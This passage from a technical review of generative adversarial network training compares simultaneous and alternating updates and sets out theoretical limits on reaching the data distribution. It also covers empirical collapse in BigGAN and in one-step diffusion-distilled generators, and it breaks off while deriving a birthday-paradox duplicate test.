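with the minus sign for simultaneous updates and the plus sign for alternating ones. The discriminator's effective objective is the same in both cases.

Simultaneous updates therefore reward the generator for making the discriminator's gradient larger, which moves the discriminator away from points where that gradient is zero. Alternating updates penalize the generator for this instead. The penalty has the same form as the term that Munk and colleagues added to the generator's loss to help the discriminator keep up, so alternation has a similar but weaker effect without changing the loss. Under alternating updates, the discriminator's effective objective still rewards it for enlarging the generator's gradient. In the game $\theta\psi$, this outward push exactly cancels the generator's inward one, so the weights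 circle.

Minibatches make training random. Cao and Guo (2020), in *SDE approximations of GANs training and its long-run behavior*, modelled it with stochastic differential equations (SDEs), which combine a steady drift with random fluctuations. The fluctuations have the same size in both models, in proportion to the square root of the learning rate divided by the batch size. The orders differ in the generator's drift, where alternating updates add

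$$-h\,\big(\nabla_\psi g_\theta\big)\, g_\psi,$$

with $g_\theta$ and $g_\psi$ denoting the gradients of $V$ for the two networks. This term is the change in the generator's gradient caused by the discriminator's latest step. (A remark in the paper prints it with an extra factor of ½, which does not match the paper's own equation for the drift.) In the game $\theta\psi$ the term equals $-h\theta$, a pull straight towards the solution.

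Cao and Guo proved that their alternating model predicts averages over random runs with an error of order $h^2$. The simultaneous model has an error of order $h$ without a finite-step correction. Both bounds hold over a fixed length of training and assume smooth gradients.

Alternating updates drift away from the equilibrium when the gradients are noisy. If each gradient in the game $\theta\psi$ has independent random error with variance $s^2$, the average of $Q$ rises by exactly $2h^2s^2$ per cycle. With $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, it goes from 1 to 3 in 100 cycles, which puts the weights at a typical distance of about 1.7 from the equilibrium. Simultaneous updates without noise get about as far in 100 cycles, but their drift speeds up as the distance grows, while the drift caused by noise in alternating updates slows down.

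Cao and Guo also warn that letting the generator move first turns the minimax problem into a maximin problem, which may have a different solution. This is a concern if each player trains to its optimum before the other moves. If each player takes one step at a time, the generator-first and discriminator-first versions follow the same sequence of updates apart from the first, and in the game $\theta\psi$ only the sign of $h\theta\psi$ in $Q$ changes.

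### Tests on neural GANs

The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020) and *FusedProp* (2020) both report that practitioners mostly alternate the two updates, and give stability as a reason.

Zhang and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10, using both simultaneous and alternating updates. With plain gradient steps and a DCGAN architecture, alternating updates converged faster and reached a better FID. With AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, the final scores were similar, but alternating updates needed far fewer iterations. A deeper network showed the same pattern. Optimistic updates, which use the previous gradient to anticipate the other network's next update, helped simultaneous training but not alternating training. This suggests that optimistic and alternating updates correct the same problem.

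Lee and colleagues report larger differences for the same loss with Adam. The scores are mean FIDs.

| Images | Simultaneous | Alternating | Same learning rates in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.97 | 1.85 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.0 | 24.2 | no |
| Bedrooms | 131.2 | 9.0 | yes |

The digit and bedroom tests used the same learning rates for both update orders, but nobody tuned those rates for simultaneous updates. Simultaneous updates need smaller steps in theory, so a score of 131.2 may mean the rates were too high. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues tuned each order separately, choosing between two learning rates for each network. Simultaneous training did best with the lower rate for both networks, so an even lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

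*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) addresses this concern more directly with a sweep of learning rates for GANs with the original loss. Across the sweep, alternating updates performed better than simultaneous ones, and their results varied less between runs. Together, these tests support alternating as the default. However, they measure image quality and do not show whether the weights settle or whether the generator reaches the data distribution.

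Comparing the two methods by number of iterations favours alternating updates, because a simultaneous step can take less time than an alternating cycle. A simultaneous step can share much of the computation between the two networks' gradients, or compute them in parallel. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) then counts it as taking the time of one gradient evaluation, and an alternating cycle as taking two. By that count, alternating updates save time only if they cut the number of iterations by more than half.

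## Whether finite networks trained on finite data can reach the data distribution

Neither update order changes what the two networks can represent or how many training images they have. The 2014 proof sets both limits aside.

### Convex in the distribution, not in the weights

The JSD is convex in $p_g$, but $p_g$ depends on the weights through a non-linear network, so the JSD is usually not convex in the weights. Even with $D^*$ at every step, gradient descent on the weights can be guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where no small change of the weights lowers the JSD to first order.

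Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The generator has a single weight, $\theta$, which it uses in several places, so that $G(z) = z + \theta^3 - 3\theta$. It matches the data at $\theta \approx 2.10$. Training starts at $\theta = -2$, where the generator's mean is $-2$. Gradient descent increases $\theta$, which raises the mean, until $\theta = -1$, where the mean is 2. Any small change of $\theta$ from there lowers the mean, so training stops with a JSD of about 0.11. To reach 2.10, $\theta$ would have to pass through 1, where the mean is $-2$ again.

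The discriminator is optimal throughout, and the two Gaussians overlap everywhere, so neither a lagging discriminator nor a flat JSD causes the failure.

A larger network might have another weight that shifts the mean further. But it generates all its samples with the same weights, so the least-squares fit that Huang and Zhang found in the generator step can deviate from the path of the ideal flow.

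### Games without an equilibrium

The generator in that example could match the data. If no setting of the weights can, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that none exists for data from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ in every direction, when the generator is linear, $G(z) = Wz + u$ with standard Gaussian noise, and $W$ is constrained so that it cannot lengthen any vector. Many practical GANs limit their layers in a similar way.

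In one dimension with $\sigma = 2$, the generator's Gaussian is always narrower than the data's. At an equilibrium the discriminator must be optimal for the current generator. The odds $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$ grow without limit far from the generator's centre, because the narrower Gaussian thins out faster. For a generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $D^*$ is 0.33 at 0 and 0.94 at 3. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower its loss by shifting all its samples to the right, and a larger shift always lowers it further. The same holds for every other generator in the class, so no pair of networks is an equilibrium.

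Farnia and Ozdaglar prove similar results for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN. These games do have an equilibrium if the data are narrower than the noise and $W$ may not shrink any vector, even though the generator then cannot match the data. A generator that matches the data exactly always forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator.

Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard GAN designs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. At a Nash equilibrium, the extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six runs the loss fell quickly and the images lost their quality. The trained generator and discriminator were therefore not at a Nash equilibrium in any run, but the test does not show whether the game had no Nash equilibrium or training had not reached one.

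They propose a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of a modified game:

$$V^{\text{prox}}(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G, \tilde D) - \lambda\,\|\tilde D - D\|^2$$

In the proximal version of the GAN game, the discriminator may respond to the generator's move but incurs a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with how far it moves. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the original game, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the generator the 2014 objective $C(G)$. For Wasserstein GANs, the available generator closest to the data distribution provably gives a proximal equilibrium, but it may still be far from that distribution.

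### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

When the generator matches the data distribution, no discriminator does better than answering ½ everywhere. Training relies on the converse, that if no discriminator does better than this, the generator has matched the data. Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper proves the converse for discriminators that can be any function, but the converse fails for discriminators of limited size.

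Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the critic is a quadratic function of $x$. Such a critic can compare only the mean and the mean square. A generator that outputs 1 or $-1$ with equal probability has the same mean, 0, and the same mean square, 1, so every quadratic critic gives it the same average score as the data. A generator needs only a few more outputs to match the data under higher-degree polynomial critics. Ten well-chosen numbers with suitable probabilities match the Gaussian average of every polynomial up to degree 19, but the JSD between their distribution and the data is still $\log 2$, its largest possible value.

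Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a similar result for neural networks. They replaced the logarithm in $V$ with a bounded concave function $\phi$ and defined the neural net distance

$$d(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\phi(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\phi(1 - D(x))] - 2\phi(½),$$

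where the maximum runs over discriminators with $p$ weights. With $\phi = \log$ and no limit on the discriminator, this is twice the JSD.

Let $\phi$ take values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Let $L_\phi$ be the largest slope of $\phi$, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the discriminator's output can change with its weights. Now take a generator that has stored $m$ random real samples and outputs only those. Its distance from the data is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, if

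$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. The proof counts discriminators.

1. Fix one discriminator. The average of $\phi(1 - D)$ over the $m$ stored samples differs from its average over the data by more than $\varepsilon/4$ only with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2$.
2. Choose a finite grid of weight settings such that every possible setting lies within $\varepsilon/(8LL_\phi)$ of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about $p\log(LL_\phi\,p/\varepsilon)$.
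3. With $m$ as large as the bound requires, the failure probabilities for all the grid points together are still below $e^{-p}$.
4. Moving from any discriminator to its nearest grid point changes each average by at most $\varepsilon/8$. The two averages therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ for every discriminator.
5. If the averages were equal, the discriminator would in effect be comparing the data with themselves, and since $\phi$ is concave its best score would be $2\phi(½)$. The distance is therefore at most $\varepsilon/2$, which is within the bound.

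The number of samples depends on the size of the discriminator, not on the complexity of the data. Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because it still has only $p$ weights.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, $m$ is about 100 million for a discriminator with a million weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A generator with that many different images would look varied to any person, so the theorem doesn't rule out very good generators. It also doesn't show that training leads to a stored list. A later test, which counts duplicates among generated images, gives a rough idea of how many distinct images real generators produce.

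By the same argument, the neural net distance measured on samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distance if the training set has at least $m$ images. The JSD and the Wasserstein distance lack this property. Arora and colleagues drew two sets of samples from the same high-dimensional Gaussian, scaled so that a typical sample lies at distance 1 from the centre. The JSD between the two sets is $\log 2$ and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Adding noise, as Arjovsky and Bottou proposed, leaves the JSD within $1/m$ of $\log 2$ unless the noise is larger than about $1/\sqrt{\log m}$. A discriminator of limited size therefore makes it possible to learn from a finite sample, but the distance it measures can be almost zero for the wrong distribution.

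### Mixtures of generators

Arora and colleagues also give a toy game with no equilibrium. The data are three equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle, and the generator always outputs one point. The critic is a narrow bump of height 1 that can be centred anywhere. For any generator point, the critic can score about ⅓ by centring its bump on a distant data point. But the generator can hold the score to about $-⅔$ or less by moving its point to the centre of the bump, wherever the bump is. An equilibrium score would therefore have to be both at least about ⅓ and at most about $-⅔$, which is impossible.

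A generator with three points can match the data, so an equilibrium exists, but training each network to its optimum in turn can fail to reach it. If the generator's three points start together, they stay together and jump to a different data point in every round.

Allowing a mixture of generators guarantees that an approximate equilibrium exists. Suppose that for any image, some generator outputs roughly that image. A mixture that picks a real image at random and then uses the generator for that image comes as close to the data as desired, but it may need infinitely many generators. A random selection of about $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ of them is enough, by the same grid argument as before. This finite mixture and a discriminator that always outputs ½ form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. A single network with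 an extra layer can imitate the mixture by using an additional noise variable to choose which generator's output to keep. It needs about $p^2$ weights, or a trillion if $p$ is a million.

At this equilibrium, the mixture's distribution need not match the data distribution. The bound on $m$ allows a mixture in which each generator produces only one image, which amounts to a stored list of images. Arora and colleagues add that gradient training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists.

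Their practical version uses five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Inception score of DCGAN from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with five times the weights reached 7.34. It also raised the score of a Wasserstein GAN from 3.82 to 4.04. The gain over the larger single DCGAN suggests that mixing does more than add capacity, but the Inception score does not measure distance from the data distribution.

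### A generator that no practical discriminator can reject

A large enough discriminator would detect a stored list of images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that for some generators even a much larger discriminator does not help, if local pseudorandom generators exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short string of random bits into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random bits. In a local one, each output bit depends on only a few input bits, so a shallow network can compute it.

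A function that stretches 100 bits to 200 can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings, so its output is far from random. More than 98% of all strings differ from every output in more than 20 places. A generator built on this function therefore never comes close to most of the target distribution.

Chen and colleagues extended this from bits to continuous data. Their theorem covers a broad family of targets, including the outputs of certain random networks. For each target, there is a generator of constant depth and polynomial size, fed with Gaussian noise, whose output distribution is at least a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target. But no discriminator with polynomial size, depth and slope can separate the two by more than an amount that shrinks faster than any power of $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. Another network of moderate size represents the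 target exactly, so limited generator capacity does not explain the failure. Discriminators of exponential size would detect the difference, because they can approximate any function with bounded slope.

The evidence for the assumption is good but indirect. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail to break the leading candidate, and the network discriminators that Chen and colleagues trained against it failed too. An unconditional proof would be hard to find, because they show that proving even a generator that stretches its input only slightly secure against quite small discriminators would separate two classes of circuits, a separation they call a breakthrough.

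The theorem establishes that a deceptive generator exists, but nothing suggests that gradient training from random weights would arrive at a cryptographic function. The theorem does show that a proof of $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ cannot rely only on the discriminator being unable to win. It must also use some fact about the data, the architecture or the course of training.

### A discriminator trained to its optimum on a finite set

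Chen and colleagues' result concerns averages over the true distribution, but in training the real term of $V$ is an average over a finite list of images. By the 2014 theorem, the only minimum of that training objective is a generator that reproduces the training images in equal proportions. A generator that matched a smooth true distribution would have a JSD of $\log 2$ from the training images, because a smooth distribution gives zero probability to any finite list. With unlimited networks and a perfect discriminator in every cycle, the convergence argument therefore implies that the generator would memorise the training images.

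Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied how a discriminator trained on finite data affects the generator. With probability 1, a finite set of real samples and a finite set of generated ones have no sample in common, even when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The optimal discriminator on those two sets therefore gives 1 to every real sample and 0 to every generated one, however good the generator is, whereas $D^*$ approaches ½ as $p_g$ approaches $p_{\text{data}}$. They constructed a network with one hidden layer that separates the sets by a given margin. Its number of weights is proportional to the number of samples times the dimension, which for real datasets is between a few million and hundreds of millions, similar to the size of practical discriminators.

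If the discriminator keeps scoring real and generated images a fixed margin apart, its slope must get steeper as the generated images get closer to the real ones. Suppose it gives 0.55 to a real image and 0.45 to a generated one. If the images are 0.01 apart, its slope must be at least 10 somewhere between them, and if they are 0.001 apart, at least 100. A generated sample that lands where the slope is this steep dominates the average gradient for its batch, and the generator then moves many other samples in the same direction. Thanh-Tung and colleagues suggest this as a cause of mode collapse.

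Their argument reverses some of the advice about discriminator training. They argue that with equal learning rates and a fixed number of discriminator steps, the discriminator cannot stay optimal on the training set, which limits its overfitting. The separate learning rates of Heusel and colleagues help it stay near that optimum. In two-dimensional experiments, steep slopes appeared and disappeared with equal rates but persisted with separate ones. A discriminator can thus be close to optimal on the training set but far from $D^*$. However, the analysis treats both the real and generated sets as fixed. In real training, the generated samples are new in every batch, so only the real images recur often enough to be memorised.

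One remedy is to penalise the squared slope of $D$ at random points on the lines between real and generated samples. R1 and R2 penalise the slope only at the samples, where an overfitted discriminator may already be flat, so it can still be steep between them. On handwritten digits with five discriminator steps per generator step, GANs with no penalty or with the other gradient penalties had learned nothing after 10,000 iterations, while GANs with the new penalty produced recognisable digits after 1,000. On ImageNet, the new penalty gave a higher Inception score than a penalty at the samples alone. The networks for the digits were small and used no normalisation, so the other penalties may not fail in tuned systems.

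### Infinitely wide discriminators

Overfitting would be less harmful if the network filled the gaps between training samples sensibly. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) analysed this using the theory of infinitely wide networks. As a network's hidden layers get wider, each weight needs to change less during training, and in the limit a fixed function $k(x, y)$ describes how much a training step at $x$ changes the output at $y$. This function, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights.

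Without a model of the discriminator's architecture and training, the optimal discriminator on a finite set and its gradient are undefined between the samples. Franceschi and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide discriminator trained in continuous time on a finite set is uniquely defined at every point throughout training. Its gradient is defined everywhere if the activation functions are smooth, or almost everywhere if the layers have bias terms. These results require a loss whose slope changes at a bounded rate.

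For the Wasserstein loss without a limit on the slope, they could solve the training exactly. After training for time $t$ from an initial function $f_0$, the critic is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + t\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{real}}[k(y, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{generated}}[k(y, x)]\Big),$$

with averages over the training samples and the generated ones. If the critic restarts from $f_0 = 0$ before each generator step, its slope moves the generated samples down the gradient of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure adds the average of $k$ over pairs of real samples to its average over pairs of generated samples, and subtracts twice its average over mixed pairs.

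With one real sample at 0 and one generated sample at $\theta$, the JSD is $\log 2$ at every $\theta$ except 0. If the simple kernel $k(x, y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ replaces a real network's kernel, the push on the generated sample is $-\theta e^{-\theta^2/2}$, which is $-0.61$ at $\theta = 1$ and shrinks to zero as $\theta$ approaches 0. The generated sample doesn't circle the data as it does in the Dirac-GAN, because restarting the discriminator removes the slope that would carry the sample past the data. If the discriminator kept its old values, the circling would return.

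If the kernel is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This condition holds for rectifier networks with bias terms but not for those without them. Here one of the distributions is the training set, so copying the training images again gives the minimum. However, the true distribution is also close to the training set in MMD. For a random training set of $n$ images, the MMD between them shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension, whereas the JSD stays at $\log 2$.

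Franceschi and colleagues tested the theory on eight Gaussian clusters, moving generated points freely instead of training a generator network. With the infinitely wide critic, the generated and target distributions matched perfectly, but the match was worse without bias terms. They conclude that a useful gradient does not require the slope limit of Wasserstein GANs. That conclusion is consistent with the loss they used, but it does not invalidate Arjovsky and Bottou's measurements of vanishing gradients under the minimax loss.

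Whether a generator network converges in this setting is an open problem, as Franceschi and colleagues acknowledge. Their framework gives the objective that the generator lowers, but that objective is not convex in the generator's weights. Assuming infinite width also has a drawback, because *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that theorems for networks whose weights barely move may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features.

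### Two wide networks trained in turn

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that alternating updates can bring two finite networks to an equilibrium. They consider games of the form

$$\min_\theta \max_\psi\; I_1(F_\theta) + I_2(F_\theta, H_\psi) - I_3(H_\psi),$$

where $F_\theta$ and $H_\psi$ are the outputs of the two networks on fixed lists of $n$ inputs. $I_1$ and $I_3$ must be strongly convex in those outputs, and $I_2$ must be bilinear. The game is not convex in the weights, but it has what they call hidden convexity, because it is convex–concave in what the networks compute.

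Hidden convexity helps only if the weights can move the outputs in every direction. In the example with $\theta^3 - 3\theta$, training stopped because it reached a point where the derivative of the output with respect to $\theta$ is zero. The proof excludes such points in three steps.

1. In a wide network with random Gaussian weights, the outputs respond to the weights in every direction, with high probability. This stays true as long as the weights remain within some distance of where they started.
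2. Within that region, a player whose gradient is small must be close to its best response. An earlier theorem then gives exponentially fast convergence for alternating updates with suitable fixed learning rates.
3. Fast convergence makes the total distance travelled short. If the networks are wide enough, training ends before the weights can leave the region.

Both networks have one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The game must have an equilibrium, and the inputs must be varied enough to cover their space. The width must be at least about $n^3/d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. For $n = 50{,}000$ images with $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 40 billion hidden units.

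Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list GANs among their examples because $V$ is convex in $p_g$ and concave in $D$. But their theorem does not cover GANs as people train them, because $V$ is only linear in $p_g$, not strongly convex. The theorem also assumes that each network has its own fixed inputs, while a discriminator's inputs include the generator's outputs, which change with every update.

The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists, on the grounds that in a GAN this corresponds to a generator that can match the data exactly. In the plain GAN game, the generator's distribution at that equilibrium is the data distribution. But the theorem requires strongly convex terms for both players, and adding them can move the equilibrium away from the data distribution.

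Suppose the data contain image A with probability 0.8 and image B with probability 0.2. Let a critic assign a score $f$ to each image, and add simple quadratic penalties:

$$f\cdot(p_{\text{data}} - p_g) + \tfrac{a}{2}\|p_g\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2$$

With $a = 1$ the only equilibrium is $p_g = (0.65, 0.35)$, and with $a = 0.1$ it is about $(0.77, 0.23)$. Only $a = 0$ gives the data distribution, and then the generator's term is no longer strongly convex. Reducing the penalty brings the equilibrium closer to the data but raises the theorem's bound on the number of iterations, which grows as the inverse cube of the strong convexity.

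## What trained image GANs show about convergence and its failures

Nobody can check the conditions of these theorems for a GAN trained on photographs, because the density $p_{\text{data}}$ is unknown. Researchers can still observe that some real runs oscillate around a point, some collapse, some produce too little variety, and some match the data closely on every available score.

### Weights that spiral around a saddle point

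Until 2019 it was unclear whether image GANs rotate around a solution as the Dirac-GAN does. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested this with the non-saturating loss and the penalised Wasserstein loss on a mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For each run, they drew a straight line from the starting weights to the best-scoring weights. Along this line and slightly past its end, they measured the cosine of the angle between the line and the networks' update direction.

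If training moves straight to the end point, the cosine is near 1 before that point and near −1 after it. If training circles, the updates are perpendicular to the line and the cosine is near 0, except for a bump beside the end point, because that point never lies exactly at the centre of rotation. Every GAN showed the bump, and most also showed the change of sign. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian had large imaginary parts, and in most runs their real parts had the sign that indicates attraction, so the weights were near a point that they would spiral into.

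That point was not a local Nash equilibrium. Berard and colleagues computed the curvature of each network's loss with the other network fixed, and found that the generator's loss always curved downwards in some directions. The generator was at a saddle point, so it could have lowered its loss by moving alone, although its images still scored well.

A saddle point of the generator's loss can be stable because the discriminator reacts when the generator moves. In their three-weight example, the generator has weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the discriminator has one weight $\varphi$, and training is stationary at $(\theta_1, \theta_2, \varphi) = (1, 1, 0)$. With $\varphi$ fixed at 0, the generator's loss is $(\theta_2 - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, so moving $\theta_1$ either way lowers it. But if $\theta_1$ rises, the discriminator lowers $\varphi$, and a negative $\varphi$ pushes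 $\theta_1$ back down. The eigenvalues of the game at this point are $-0.18$ and $-0.41 \pm 3.27i$. All have negative real parts, so nearby weights spiral in toward it.

The evidence comes from favourable conditions. Berard and colleagues used extragradient updates, which take a trial step and then apply the gradient found there, because ordinary gradient steps were unstable on the Gaussians. For the images, they combined extragradient with Adam. They also computed only the largest eigenvalues, so they could have missed weakly unstable directions. Still, the result agrees with that of Farnia and Ozdaglar, who found that the loss of trained generators kept falling when the discriminator was held fixed.

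### Controlled-Minimax

Later image GANs still oscillate. *Controlled-Minimax* reports runs of StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data, whose FID was still moving up and down after seven days. To damp the oscillation, its method differentiates the training equations once more, so that they describe accelerations. It then adds a friction force of strength $\lambda$ against each network's velocity and a cross term of strength $\beta$ that couples the two networks. By the paper's theorem, the velocity decays exponentially if $\lambda$ exceeds $2C$, where $C$ bounds the second derivatives of the value function.

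When the velocity decays, the weights stop moving, though not necessarily at the solution. Every term in these equations is proportional to a velocity, so the weights can rest at any position once the velocity is zero.

The algorithm also differs from the equations. It multiplies each network's ordinary step by $1 - \lambda$ and adds $\beta$ times the other network's gradient. In the Dirac-GAN the theorem would require $\lambda > 1$, which would make both networks step in the wrong direction, but the image experiments use $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.1. Near the Dirac-GAN's solution, the algorithm's eigenvalues are $-\beta/2 \pm i(1 - \lambda)/2$, so all the damping comes from the $\beta$ term. If we write the discriminator's logit as $-\psi x$ instead of $\psi x$, which leaves the game unchanged, the real part becomes $+\beta/2$ and the weights spiral outwards.

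The image results are better than this theory would lead us to expect.

| Images | FID without control | Best FID with control |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 ± 0.24 | 2.91 ± 0.02 |
| Cats | 10.48 ± 0.44 | 8.18 ± 0.16 |
| Faces | 7.81 ± 0.39 | 5.46 ± 0.16 |

The ranges show how much the FID varied during the seventh day, not how much it differed between runs. Of the 27 combinations of dataset and settings, 25 beat the uncontrolled run. Image quality improved and fluctuated less, but nobody measured whether the weights stopped changing.

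### Sudden collapse in BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained larger GANs than anyone before them, with up to eight times the usual batch size. Their model, BigGAN, lowered the best FID on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4. But the larger runs collapsed, with image quality falling from its peak to its lowest point within a few hundred iterations. The baseline was stable for a million iterations with a batch size of 256, but collapsed after 732,000 with a batch size of 2,048. Wider networks collapsed after about 295,000.

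Brock and colleagues tried many ways to prevent collapse. In some tests, they restored weights saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, made one change, and resumed training.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit the largest singular value of the generator's weight matrices | The values stop growing, but training still collapses |
| R1 penalty of strength 10 | No collapse, but the Inception score falls by 45% |
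| R1 penalty of strength 1 | No collapse, but the Inception score falls by 20% |
| Raise either learning rate before the collapse | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the discriminator's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's learning rate | Later collapse, but the images stop improving |
| Take more discriminator steps | No effect, or later collapse with little further improvement |
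| Freeze the generator | The discriminator remains stable and its loss slowly falls towards zero |
| Freeze the discriminator | The generator collapses at once |

After the discriminator was frozen, its loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. The two-image game failed in the same way when its discriminator was frozen. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator has to stay optimal for training to be stable, which fits the 2014 argument. But favouring the discriminator with extra steps did not prevent collapse, so either an optimal discriminator is not sufficient or the extra steps did not produce one.

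A test for memorisation supports the second explanation. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50–55% of held-out photographs, which is about chance. They were close to optimal for the training set but far from $D^*$, which Thanh-Tung and colleagues later argued can happen. Training was stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations on a dataset of 292 million images, over a hundred times as many as in ImageNet, which also suggests that memorisation contributed to the collapse.

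Brock and colleagues let BigGAN's training collapse and reported results from weights saved before the collapse. The penalty that Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin had proved sufficient for local convergence stabilised training, but the unstable runs produced better images.

### Collapse and decline in one-step generators

Since BigGAN, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, which makes generation slow. Researchers have returned to adversarial training to turn a trained diffusion model into a generator that needs only one step.

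Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, trained a generator and a discriminator with about 16 billion weights in total. The generator produces two seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels in one step. Adversarial training applied directly to the diffusion model collapsed, so they first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model's outputs in a single step. The resulting generator made blurry images but was a workable starting point for adversarial training.

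Training also required a gradient penalty. R1 needs second derivatives, which the software for training very large networks did not support, so Lin and colleagues instead penalised $(D(x) - D(x + n))^2$, where $D$ is the discriminator's logit, $x$ is a real sample and $n$ is a little Gaussian noise. To first order, the difference is the gradient of $D$ times the noise, so the average penalty is the noise variance times the squared gradient. Without this term, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain blocks of colour. *SeedVR2* (2025), a one-step system for restoring video, builds on the same method and changes the losses to make training more stable.

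Even with the penalty, training did not run to convergence. The image model was taken after 350 generator updates, when quality began to fall, and the video model was trained for 300 more. Human raters preferred the one-step images to the diffusion model's 25-step images for visual quality, by 37 percentage points. But they preferred the 25-step images for correct structure, by 13 points, and for fit to the prompt, by 8. Structural errors often appeared where a small change in the noise moved the output from one kind of image to another. Lin and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply enough, so it produces mixtures of the two.

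Other systems declined more slowly. *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026) reports that Diffusion-GAN, an earlier method that adds a discriminator to diffusion training, improved at first but began to diverge after about 1.3 million steps. The paper's own method remained stable in the same comparison.

Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained a one-step version of the text-to-image model SDXL using only an adversarial loss and a gradient penalty. Their discriminator passes each image through a fixed, pretrained image network, mixes the resulting features with random weights and scores the mixture with small trainable networks. Training collapsed when the trainable part used an ordinary transformer. With a transformer that limits how sharply its output can change with its input, training went well at first, but then the FID oscillated and slowly got worse.

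The cause seems to have been the random mixture, which stayed the same throughout training, rather than the discriminator memorising its training images. Two standard remedies for memorisation, both of which alter the images at random, barely changed the best FID. The discriminator's average logit was about 5 higher for real images than for generated ones, but the difference fell to about 0 when Li and colleagues replaced the mixture with a new random one. Newly trained classifiers also found real and generated images harder to tell apart through the old mixture than through a new one. The generator had removed the differences that the old mixture made visible and kept others, which is a practical example of the blind spots that Arora and colleagues described for limited discriminators.

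Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and a stricter form of R1 lowered it to 11.03. The discriminator produces many logits per image, and the usual R1 penalises only the slope of their average. If one logit has slope 5 and another −5, the average has slope 0 and the penalty is 0. The stricter form penalises the mean of the squared slopes, which is 25 in this example.

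The result is better than the FID of 19.29 that SDXL reached with many steps, but training remains sensitive to the choice of discriminator. A larger pretrained network in the discriminator worsened the FID from 12.08 to 16.33. Li and colleagues attribute this to the balance between generator and discriminator, which their method does not resolve.

One-step generators can also be trained without an adversarial game. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels for one such generator, which follows a flow of samples.

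### Counting duplicates with the birthday paradox

A GAN can also train smoothly and still produce too little variety. Arora and colleagues had proved that a generator that produces only a limited set of images can satisfy a discriminator of finite size. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real generators behave this way. Hundreds of thousands of images are too many to look through, so they estimated the number of distinct images from duplicates in small samples.

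Suppose a generator produces $N$ distinct images with equal probability. A batch of $s$ images contains $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. The probability that the batch has no duplicate is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{s-1}\Big(1 - \frac{i}{N}\Big) \approx \exp\Big(-\frac{s(s-1)}{2N}\Big).$$

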